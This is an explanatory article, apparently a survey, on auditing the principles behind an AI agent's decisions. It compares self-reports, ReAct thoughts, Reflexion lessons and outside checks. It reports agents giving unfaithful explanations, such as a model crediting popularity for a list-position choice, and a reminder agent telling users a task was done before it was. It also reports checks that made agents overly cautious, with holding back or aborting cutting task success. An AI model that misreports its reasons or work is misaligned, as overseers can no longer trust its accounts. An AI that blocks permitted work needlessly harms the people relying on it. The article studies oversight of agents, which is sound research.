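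4. **Verify.** A separate judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation. CHIVE discards investigations with low scores.

An investigation with Opus costs one or two dollars. One investigation concerned a user's request for Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, `max` and then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

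When the investigating agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The error still appeared in about 93% of answers when the function stood alone, which suggests that the rest of the script wasn't confusing Gemma. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did reduced the rate only to about 73%, and with the names `upper` and `lower` the rate was about 57%. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggest, even though it often worked through the calculation correctly before misstating the range.

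CHIVE also found a position bias like the purchasing agent's. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 answers, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. With the show at the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

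Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by their *counterfactual simulatability*, a measure from Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023). An explanation scores well if it helps a reader predict how the model would behave on changed inputs. For example, "the parameter names misled it" implies that neutral names would prevent the error, which the reader can check, while "it was careless" doesn't predict the effect of any particular edit.

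To get questions with known answers, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent had thought them worth testing. The labels come from the measured rates, so a mistake in CHIVE's explanation doesn't make them wrong.

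Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were trained in two ways. One had the model answer yes or no to claims about itself. The other had it write an open-ended explanation of its behaviour, including the causes and the experiments that supported them.

The yes-or-no training worked better. Both models improved on investigations they hadn't seen and on questions with planted hints, a type of question they hadn't been trained on. Open-ended training gave mixed results. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model attributed the answer to a hint with 68% accuracy, up from 59%. The smaller model learned to cite hints whether or not they had affected its answer. On moral questions where the user had stated an opinion, it cited that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

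The trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. This conflicts with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that explanations improved prediction. That study used classification decisions with a fixed set of facts, whereas the CHIVE prompts are longer and messier.

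An auditor may learn more from a trained agent by asking "Would you have bought this box if it had been last in the list?" than by asking "Why did you buy it?", because the first question names the suspected cause, while the second requires the model to find it among everything in the prompt. But she has to suspect list position before she can ask about it, and if she can rerun the agent, she can test the suspicion directly.

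### No self-advantage on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues then applied Binder's test. They trained one copy each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and another copy of each on a shared set of claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. All four trained models came close to or matched Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts and had no training on either model's behaviour.

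For a manager, the comparison with Opus may matter more than the one between Qwen and Llama. It suggests that, without thousands of training examples, a strong model can audit a weaker one about as well as the weaker one can audit itself. It doesn't show what to do when the agent is already the strongest model available. The researchers also compared Qwen3.5-397B with Opus, but they didn't train an outside model to predict Qwen3.5-397B's decisions.

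They also tested whether looking inside a model would help an outside reader. Opus 4.8 estimated the probability of each claim from the transcript alone, then again with one of three tools that read the target's internal activity. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about this activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it down into labelled features. When the target was Gemma-3-27B, Opus rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a false one 81.4% of the time from the transcript alone, and 81.0%, 80.8% and 81.2% with the three tools. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates worse.

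The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Better tools might find the link. But a snapshot of internal activity might not contain it, and then even an agent with a clear view of its own activity could fail to identify what determined a purchase.

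### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares each target's predictions about itself with those of a trained outsider.

| Study | What the models predicted | Target | Outsider | Target's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up question would sway an answer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 74.5% | 76.5% |
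| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | A second copy of Qwen3-8B | About 88% | 78.5% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No advantage | No advantage |

Li's and Karvonen's teams used nearly the same pair of models, so the choice of models can't be the main reason their results differ. Their tasks, however, were very different. In Li's, the model predicted a single letter, which it could do by answering the question without the hint. In Karvonen's, it had to predict a change in how often something happened across many long answers. The self-advantage appeared in Li's task but not in Karvonen's, as we would expect if it comes from self-simulation.

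But this doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage for hints and follow-up questions. Li's task required the model to name the new answer, which favours simulation, but Qwen also led on the simpler question of whether its answer would change. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know why the results conflict, and suggest that the effect may be fragile.

They also suggest that variety makes a self-advantage harder to learn. Both models may need to learn the target's general habits before the target can start to use private information. Learning those habits takes few examples when there is one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough when there are thousands of different behaviours. Li's results are at least compatible with this, because self-explanation was quick to learn. Llama reached 71% of its final score with less than 1% of the data for feature descriptions,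 compared with 35% for Qwen.

The choice of questions may also have hidden an advantage that the trained models have over an outside reader. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes from the test set because they wanted behaviours that a reader could reasonably predict. This makes the labels cleaner but favours the outside reader. When they put those claims back, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, mostly because of the vague claims. So Qwen learned something from the training that Opus couldn't get from the transcript. It isn't known whether Llama would have learned it equally well, because the comparison between Qwen and Llama used the filtered set.

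Changes in behaviour during training seem a less likely cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty similar to the one Guo's team used. It kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost the same, but Qwen's predictions didn't improve.

On balance, models can learn to predict some of their own short answers better than outsiders can. Nobody has shown the same for the varied behaviour that CHIVE collects, which is closer to what an auditor of agents would face. The negative result on CHIVE comes from two models with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5's tiny advantage at predicting itself in Binder's study suggests that weaker models may be worse at this.

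### Noticing a disturbance inside the model

Another line of research tests whether models notice changes to their own internal activity, without comparing them with a trained outsider. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity associated with a concept, such as bread, then added it during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Someone who reads only the prompt can't know about the injection, because the text contains no sign of it. The best models detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

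*Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that a model can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify the concept.

These experiments are evidence that models have some access to their internal states, but a principle audit has to establish what drives the agent's choices. A model that correctly names "bread" has identified a concept present in its activity, but hasn't shown that the concept influenced any decision. If the manager's agent reported the concept "first" while buying paper, she still wouldn't know whether the order of the list had affected the purchase or whether the agent had only registered it.

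An agent's habitual principles also don't stand out the way an injected concept does. The injected concept doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas a preference for the top of the list is part of how the agent normally works. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their three tools. Such tools had helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, which often appear as concepts unrelated to the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something that belongs in the prompt, like the name of a parameter.

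### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would need outsiders that resemble the agent in everything except its principles. Researchers could train many copies of one base model to buy office supplies, each with its own random mixture of preferences. Some preferences would be reasonable, such as a preference for low prices, and others would be biases towards a brand or a position in the list. The researchers would run counterfactual tests on one copy, the target, then train it and several other copies, the outsiders, on the same results, with a penalty to keep the target's purchases stable.

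One outsider would be a copy of the model with different preferences. If it predicted poorly, its own preferences might be the reason, so the researchers would also need to test a copy with no trained preferences. Testing an unrelated model would show how much resemblance to the original model matters, and testing a stronger model that only reads the transcripts would show whether the training was necessary.

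All of them would answer two types of question about new requests. The first concerns one choice, which the target could simulate, such as "Which box would the agent buy if the list were reversed?" The second concerns a principle, which the target couldn't identify by simulating one answer, such as "Which feature, if changed, would alter the most purchases over the next 200 requests?" The researchers would include cases where the transcript gives few clues. They would also repeat the training with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, in case a self-advantage needs more training to appear on varied requests.

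If the target did better than every outsider on both types of question, its self-audit would contain evidence that no other model could supply. If it did better only on single choices, an auditor could get the same information by rerunning the agent. If the copy without preferences did just as well on both, the manager could give the audit to that copy, which would have no bias towards the top of the list.

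## How an audit of principles differs from ReAct-style reflection

An agent in a ReAct loop writes notes about its decisions as it makes them, and some agents also review their failures before trying again. An audit may still be worth paying for, because the notes are meant to help the agent finish its task and can do that without giving the true cause of any decision.

### Thoughts that come before an action

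Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an agent that receives an observation, takes an action and receives another observation. Everything it has seen and done so far forms its context, $c_t$. It chooses each action from a set $\mathcal{A}$, which might contain "search" and "buy". ReAct enlarges this set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible piece of text. If the agent picks a piece of text instead of an ordinary action, Yao and colleagues call the text a *thought*. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only extends the agent's context:

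$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

where $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. The agent then chooses its next action with the thought in view. A purchasing agent might write "I need the price of each offer", open the supplier's page and read four prices, then write another thought about what it has read. When the task was to answer questions, the researchers had the model write a thought before every action. In longer tasks they let the model decide when to write one.

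The researchers tested ReAct with Google's PaLM-540B on tasks that included household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld and purchases in a simulated shop called WebShop. The prompts contained examples worked by people, and the researchers compared prompts with and without thoughts. The model solved 71% of 134 household games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. On 500 shopping requests, it bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without them.

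These results don't show that the content of a particular thought determined the next action. Better evidence comes from a household game that the agent had failed. The researchers deleted a false sentence from one thought, added hints to another, and let the agent continue, and it succeeded. This counterfactual test changes the thoughts themselves, but it is a single example, and the hints gave the agent new information.

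*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation for ReAct's success. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld mainly to the similarity between the worked examples and the task, and reports that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place between actions was responsible. The two findings are compatible, since a thought can change what an agent does in one game even if thoughts add little to its average score. Both findings come from older models that learned the format from examples in the prompt, so they don't show how much a current reasoning model's thoughts affect its actions.

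Yao and colleagues also suggest that people can read an agent's thoughts to learn the basis for its actions. In their study, people examined 50 question-answering runs that ended in a correct answer and found the reasoning and facts correct in 94% of them. But correct reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, because it may not be what led the agent to its answer.

### Lessons that come after a failure

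A ReAct agent that fails and starts again has no record of what went wrong. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, add a written lesson that the agent carries into its next attempt. The process has four steps:

1. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program, a fixed rule or a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and the score and writes a short lesson.
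4. The harness stores the lesson and puts it in the actor's context for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three lessons, to save space.

The model never changes. In the household games, one evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a lesson if the agent took more than 30 actions, or repeated an action more than three times and got the same response. With lessons, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

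The lessons also seem to help beyond the record itself. On a set of 100 questions, they raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its previous attempt did. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent with a Reflexion memory that holds up to three lessons, and van Duijn and colleagues include self-reflection among the ways current agents learn.

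Reflexion depends heavily on the evaluator, though. Shinn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 50 hardest problems from a programming benchmark, translated into Rust. It solved 60% without Reflexion, 68% when it could both test its programs and reflect on the failures, and 52% when it reflected without running tests. The researchers think that without tests it couldn't tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. Each difference from the 60% baseline is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best. In WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds on 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were unhelpful.

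### Useful lessons with a wrong diagnosis

An example from Shinn and colleagues shows how a lesson can work for the wrong reason. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it took a mug from desk 1 but overlooked the lamp on that desk. It then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there.

The agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

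The agent succeeded while keeping the order it had blamed for its earlier failure, so the order can't have prevented success. The useful part of the lesson was probably the lamp's location. A researcher could check by giving one copy of the agent only the advice about order and another only the location. The lesson worked for Reflexion's purposes, because the next attempt succeeded, but it was wrong about why the first attempt failed.

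A wrong diagnosis can also persist. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo playing the household games with Reflexion. They measured how often the agent wrote the same lesson again:

$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{\text{lessons nearly identical to an earlier one}}{\text{all lessons} - 1}$$

This rate was at least one half in 16 of the 50 games for which the agent had written lessons. None of the 121 lessons it stored in those 16 stuck games named the object that the task was about. In one game it had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*, because the agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it.

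A program then took over part of the diagnosis from the model. It searched the record for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and listed them in the prompt for the next lesson. The share of lessons that named the correct object rose to 86% (134 of 156), but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 games within ten attempts. GPT-4o-mini, using ordinary Reflexion, named the correct object in all 142 of its lessons and solved only two games.

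Both models are old, and the test for confabulation is crude. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson can name the mug and still be wrong about why the attempt failed. The new prompt also repeated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so the list of failed actions may explain only part of the rise to 86%.

The study also leaves unclear how many of these games ordinary Reflexion solved. A summary row in the results table puts the number at zero, but the column above it lists the attempts each game took, and 12 of the 16 entries are ten or lower. The text also gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these games. The study therefore doesn't establish that the new method solved more games than the old one. It is also odd that an agent could solve so many games without ever naming the right object, so it would be worth checking that each log was paired with the right task.

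Dixit and colleagues have more direct evidence that lessons can do harm. They reran the 16 games and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two games on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with lessons. But it failed the other 14, including ten that the original logs list as solved within ten attempts. Lessons may have helped in those games, or the reruns may have differed from the original runs in some other way.

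The WebShop logs suggest why lessons about purchases are often unhelpful. In the stuck runs, 56% of the lessons described the mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet. The agent had learned only that it had failed, so it had little to base a diagnosis on.

### Three meanings of "the same layer"

A sceptic might say that an audit is on the same layer as reflection, since in both a system writes about itself. "The same layer" could mean the same context, the same model or the same object of evaluation.

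A ReAct thought appears in the same context as the decision it leads to. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) contrasts such in-context reflection with an "out-of-band" design, in which a separate program reads an agent's logs after the agent has finished. A harness can also start a new conversation and prompt the same model to review an old one, which puts the review in a different context from the decision.

An agent uses a ReAct thought to decide what to do next, a Reflexion lesson to evaluate a failed attempt, and a principle audit to evaluate a rule it has applied to many decisions, including those that turned out well.

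The object of evaluation, the context and the model can vary separately. If a second model read a shopping agent's log in a new context and recommended a better search term, that would still be reflection, because the recommendation is meant to help the next attempt succeed. If the shopping agent studied the results of 200 reruns in the same conversation as its latest purchase and concluded that it favours the top of the list, that would be an audit, even though the context and the model are the same. Only the object of evaluation determines whether a text is about a principle. The context and the model affect how far a manager should trust the text.

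ReAct thoughts and audits also differ in timing. A thought comes before the action and can help cause it, so it belongs mainly to what Nelson and Narens call control. An audit comes after the action and makes a claim about what caused it. For example, an agent that writes "I'll buy the cheapest" is stating a plan, which it may or may not carry out. If it later writes "I bought it because it was the cheapest", a counterfactual test can show that explanation to be false.

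Because an agent's thoughts can cause its actions, an auditor who reruns a decision needs to restart the agent from before it wrote anything about the offers. Suppose she instead keeps the agent's original thought, "The $31 box is the cheapest, so I'll order it", and reverses the list. The agent will probably carry out its plan however the list is arranged, and she will miss any effect that the arrangement had on the thought.

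### The steps of a principle audit

A principle audit of the purchasing agent would have seven steps:

1. **Record the decision.** The auditor saves the offers in the order the agent saw them, along with its instructions, notes, tool calls and settings, and the versions of the model and harness.
2. **List candidate principles.** She asks the agent for its own account before it sees any test results, since otherwise it could simply describe them. She then adds principles that it didn't mention, including unflattering ones such as "take the first offer".
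3. **Find cases on which the candidates disagree.** She looks for lists on which the rules select different offers, or makes some by changing the order.
4. **Rerun those cases.** She runs each one several times and changes one feature at a time.
5. **Compare the results with the self-report.** The report may name the principle that best predicts the choices, name only part of it, or name something that has no effect.
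6. **Revise the rule.** She compares the principle with what the manager wants. If they differ, she changes the agent's instructions or the harness. An agent with a good principle and an inaccurate self-report may need no new rule, though the manager should stop relying on its explanations.
7. **Retest on new cases.** She checks whether the principle she found still predicts the agent's choices and whether the revision works on requests that played no part in the earlier steps.

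The last step guards against lucky findings. Suppose the auditor tests 20 features that have no effect on the agent, and accepts any result that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one feature seems to matter is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A feature that passed by luck has only a 5% chance of passing the same test again on new requests.

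An audit takes much more computation than writing a thought or a lesson. Testing 200 requests in two orders, with five runs per order, takes 2,000 runs. An auditor would therefore save audits for decisions that an agent makes often or that could do serious damage.

### One purchase in three forms

Suppose the manager tells the agent to buy the cheapest paper that has a rating of at least 4 and arrives within a week. The agent receives the four offers from the earlier table, all of which qualify. It buys the first for $36, although the second costs $31. The text below is invented.

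Before it places the order, the agent writes a ReAct thought: "The first box has a good rating and arrives in five days. $36 is a fair price, so I'll order it."

The company's accounting system then flags the purchase as too expensive, and the agent writes a Reflexion lesson: "I paid $36 when a suitable box cost $31. Next time I'll compare all the prices before I order."

An auditor runs the earlier test of list order and writes: "The agent bought the cheapest offer 92% of the time when it was listed first and 58% when it was listed last. The agent's account, 'I pick the cheapest', leaves out list position. The harness should sort the offers by price. I will retest the agent on 100 new requests."

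The lesson assumes that the agent overpaid because it didn't compare the prices. If it did compare them and still preferred the first offer, comparing them again may not help. The agent also wrote the lesson only because the accounting system flagged the purchase. When it bought the $31 box at the top of Tuesday's list, no one flagged it, so Reflexion would have produced no lesson even if the same bias had influenced the choice.

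| | ReAct thought | Reflexion lesson | Principle audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The next step | A failed attempt | A rule behind many decisions |
| Timing | Before the action | Between a failure and the next attempt | After or between decisions |
| Evidence | What the agent has read so far | The record of the attempt and its score | Reruns with changed inputs |
| Output | A plan or an observation | Advice for the next attempt | A tested claim about a cause and, if necessary, a new rule |

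### When the agent writes its own audit

The sceptic's objection is strongest when the same model writes the audit in the same context. Suppose the manager tells the agent to "audit the principle behind your last purchase", and it replies that it gave the most weight to price. The agent hasn't tested that claim, and may have copied it from a thought a few lines earlier. Its reply is only more reflection, even if it is long and carefully structured.

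The case is different if the context also contains evidence that the model didn't write. The harness could rerun the purchase with the list reversed and add the results to the conversation. Anyone could then check the agent's claim about price against those results. The agent might still write the final report, but it would no longer be the only source of evidence about itself.

An auditor can also test whether the agent's report depends on that evidence. She could give one copy of the agent the real results and another copy invented results in which list position makes no difference. If both copies reach the same conclusion, the evidence hasn't affected the report, and she should treat it as an ordinary self-report.

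Even with good evidence, a model may interpret a record differently when it believes it is judging itself. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults, which psychologists call *actor-observer asymmetry*. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for the same tendency.

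GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures, each with two plausible causes, one within the agent, such as a bug in its code, and one outside it, such as vague instructions. Six models, including GPT-5.1, then judged every record twice, each time choosing between the internal and the external cause. The record stayed the same, but one prompt told the model that it was the agent reflecting on its own work, and the other told it that it was an outside auditor.

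In the half of the records where an agent worked for a person, the role changed the answer in 6% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. In the other half, where one agent carried out another's plan, the range was 26% to 39%.

Changes due to chance would go in each direction about equally often. When GPT-5.1 judged the 100 records with two agents, in 23 cases it blamed circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the auditor. It did the reverse in only three. Its role therefore seems to have affected its judgement. On the records with a person, the split was five to one, too few cases to support a conclusion.

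The prompt in this experiment only assigned the models the role of "actor"; they hadn't done the work they were judging. An agent reviewing its own purchases could show more or less of this bias. The records were also designed to have no correct answer, so the results show inconsistency but not which role gives better judgements.

Li and colleagues also ran tests in which the cause of each failure was known. A model answered questions about financial reports or databases using evidence that another component had retrieved. The cause of a failure was external if the necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong. On the financial questions, three models that simply diagnosed each case were right 44% to 53% of the time. Having them judge each case as both a defensive actor and a critical observer barely helped, with accuracy between 43% and 55%.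 On the database questions, this approach raised one model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and made little difference to the other two.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to state its first reaction, challenge it with the evidence and reach a conclusion. It was right 71.2% of the time on the financial questions and 61.4% on the database questions. This model was trained on similar cases and the others were not, so the comparison doesn't show how much the three-part format contributed. The model's answers still changed with its role in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases.

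Telling an agent to act as an auditor doesn't make its judgement independent. A manager who uses the same model as agent and auditor could have it judge each record in both roles and send the disagreements to someone else. She could also replace "Was this failure your fault?" with a narrower question, such as "Did the agent choose the cheapest offer less often when that offer came last?"

### Designs that look for a tendency

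*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) proposes an agent that questions itself in a way close to a principle audit. After each action, the agent considers whether the action matched its habits, which tendency drove the decision and whether that tendency was biased. It then decides how to adjust the tendency.

The design represents tendencies as four states, such as "calm" and "impulsive", and a table $P_t$ of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent's written reflection, $R_t$, changes this table:

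$$P_{t+1} = \text{Normalize}\left(P_t + \eta\, \Delta(R_t)\right)$$

A language model turns the reflection into a set of changes, $\Delta(R_t)$. $\eta$ controls their size, and the normalisation makes each row of probabilities add up to 1 again. This reflection changes how likely the agent is to be impulsive, whereas a Reflexion lesson would only add text to the agent's memory.

Liu tested the mechanism in a simulation that used no language model. Liu ran five identical agents for 600 steps and repeated this 30 times. Instead of written reflection, a formula scored how well an agent's behaviour suited its personal needs, which drifted at random, and then strengthened or weakened the state the agent was in. The agents developed different lasting habits, while agents whose tables stayed fixed did not.

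The simulation shows that such a mechanism can produce and change habits. But the formula always adjusted the state the agent had been in, so it could never adjust the wrong state. A language model that has to work out which tendency drove a decision could easily pick the wrong one, and the simulation can't show how often that would happen.

Liu also used a real language model, DeepSeek-Chat, to interview the agents and hold group discussions. The prompts included each agent's dominant state and scores for traits such as risk-taking, so the model's accurate descriptions show that it could put a profile into words but don't show that it could discover one.

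The design would make a proper test fairly easy, because the harness stores the current state and passes it to the language model when the model chooses an action. A researcher could change "calm" to "impulsive", rerun the decision and see whether the action changes. She could then ask the model which tendency drove its decision and compare the answer with the result.

VIGIL instead looks for faults from outside. It reads another agent's event log and uses fixed rules to label each event with an emotion, such as relief after a success or anxiety after a delay. These labels don't imply that the agent feels anything. VIGIL uses them to sort recent behaviour into strengths, opportunities and failures, then proposes changes to the agent's prompt and code.

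Cruz tested VIGIL on an artificial agent that set reminders. In all 12 events in its log, the agent told the user that the reminder was set before the system had confirmed it. After Cruz applied VIGIL's proposed changes, premature messages fell from 12 to zero, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. Cruz didn't compare VIGIL with another way of fixing the agent. The second run also used the same conditions as the first, so the test doesn't show whether the repair works on new requests.

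VIGIL also didn't test which principle had led the agent to choose one option over another. It searches the log for events that went wrong, and a biased choice may not produce such an event.

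## Whether an accurate audit changes what the agent does next

An auditor may correctly find that the purchasing agent favours the top of the list, but this helps the manager only if the agent then buys better. That requires finding the principle behind the purchases, choosing a better one and getting the agent to act on it. Any of these steps can fail. The auditor might blame price when list position was the cause, replace the position bias with a preference for famous brands that is no better, or write a good rule that the agent ignores.

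The chance that an audit works as intended is the product of the chances of success at each stage:

$$P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{choose} \mid \text{find}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{find and choose})$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.28. Perfect accuracy in finding principles would raise it only to 0.35, while always acting on the new rule would raise it to 0.56. The formula leaves out lucky repairs, such as the Reflexion lesson that was wrong about the mistake but included the lamp's location.

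### Finding a fault

An agent that reviews its own work has to recognise which decisions were wrong, or it may change the ones that were right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

Newer results are more mixed. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise its answers to 1,859 difficult exam-style questions and revise them if they seemed wrong. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.4% without outside feedback, and the average cost per question rose from 29 to 45 cents.

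Self-correction is less dependable in agents. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. When the agents reflected on their own work, five of the six completed fewer shop tasks, but all six completed more airline tasks. Whether self-correction helps seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

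Yang and colleagues' system, NOD, divides the work among three roles. A Navigator keeps a written record of what the customer wants, which limits apply and what remains to be done. An Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. If a proposed action would change something, such as by placing an order, a Director first checks it against the record, the conversation and the company's rules. The Director can approve it, send it back for revision or abort it.

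GPT-5.1 is the Director in the full system. In one variant, the same small model plays all three roles, so it proposes an action and then audits it. The table shows average success rates for the four Qwen3 models, over three trials each:

| Arrangement | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| One agent that reflects on its own work | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| One agent that holds back when unsure | 31.5% | 37.7% |
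| Three agents that propose actions and vote | 39.7% | 39.2% |
| A solver, a verifier and a finaliser | 40.1% | 38.0% |
| Written record, no Director | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Written record, same model as Director | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Written record, GPT-5.1 as Director, no power to abort | 55.2% | 46.5% |
| Written record, GPT-5.1 as Director, full powers | 53.4% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues say that their design helps even when one small model plays every role, but nearly all of the improvement over an agent with no written record comes from the record alone. Adding the same model as Director changed success by −1.2 points in the shop and +0.5 points at the airline.

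GPT-5.1 was a more useful Director. It is a different model from the agent and a stronger one, so either its independence or its ability could explain the difference. When GPT-5.1 played all three roles, it completed 69.3% of shop tasks and 54.0% of airline tasks, compared with 60.8% and 52.0% when it worked alone. This suggests that a strong model may be able to audit itself usefully, but the record might explain this gain too, since the researchers report no version in which GPT-5.1 kept the record without a Director.

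The Director checks one action at a time against the rules. This is closer to a compliance check than to a principle audit, and it would miss a position bias that breaks no rule.

### When checking makes an agent too cautious

A check can reduce mistakes simply by stopping the agent from acting. Yang and colleagues measured the share of completed high-stakes actions that were correct. A method that made GPT-5.1 hold back when unsure raised this share in the shop from 86.6% to 96.5%, but lowered its success rate from 60.8% to 25.4%. When Ministral-3-14B served as its own Director, the share of correct actions rose from 80.8% to 90.6%, while its success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.9%.

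The power to abort has the same drawback. In the Qwen3 experiments, about 34% of aborted actions in the shop and 24% at the airline came from tasks that the unchecked agent completed at least half the time. Many of these attempts had already gone wrong, so aborting them may have done little harm, but some might have recovered. A stricter Director made Qwen3-14B's actions more accurate in both settings but lowered its success rate in the shop. At the airline, a moderate Director gave the highest success rate.

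Across the four Qwen3 models, the full system also reduced the rate of failures caused mainly by policy violations, from 20.6% to 9.2% in the shop and from 31.7% to 10.5% at the airline. GPT-5.1 both served as Director and classified these failures, so it might have missed the same violations in both roles. The researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 91.

### Choosing a better principle

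An auditor who knows which rule an agent followed can still replace that rule with a worse one if she judges it by a single result. Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

Suppose supplier A has delivered 270 of its last 300 orders on time, and supplier B has delivered 180 of its last 300. The agent orders from A, and the parcel arrives late. The on-time rates are now

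$$A: \frac{270}{301} \approx 0.897 \qquad B: \frac{180}{300} = 0.600$$

A is still a much better choice than B. If the agent switches to B because of the late parcel, it can expect about 40 late deliveries in its next 100 orders instead of about 10.

An agent that writes a lesson after every failure will often write lessons about good decisions that turned out badly. If it sensibly orders from A 100 times, about ten parcels will arrive late, and it will write a lesson about each one.

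*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons mislead language models. The study used 256 invented scenarios, each with a recurring task and two tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned its outcome. A model read the script and wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. In a new session, the same model received the log, the previous outcome and one item from memory, then chose a tool for the next run.

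When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models in the study chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson about that failure. The rate was only 0.4% when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson, even though the models still knew about the failure and saw the same log. It was also 0.4% when the lesson had been written after a success. When the models read the lesson about the failure after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. So the rate rose well above zero only when the models had both the news of the failure and the lesson about it.

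The effect varied widely across models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time with the lesson and 4.3% with the irrelevant fact. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in these comparisons. Suppliers A and B differ in reliability by 30 percentage points, so a lesson with the average effect would make the next order about 3 points less likely to arrive on time, and a lesson with the effect seen in Qwen would make it about 10 points less likely.

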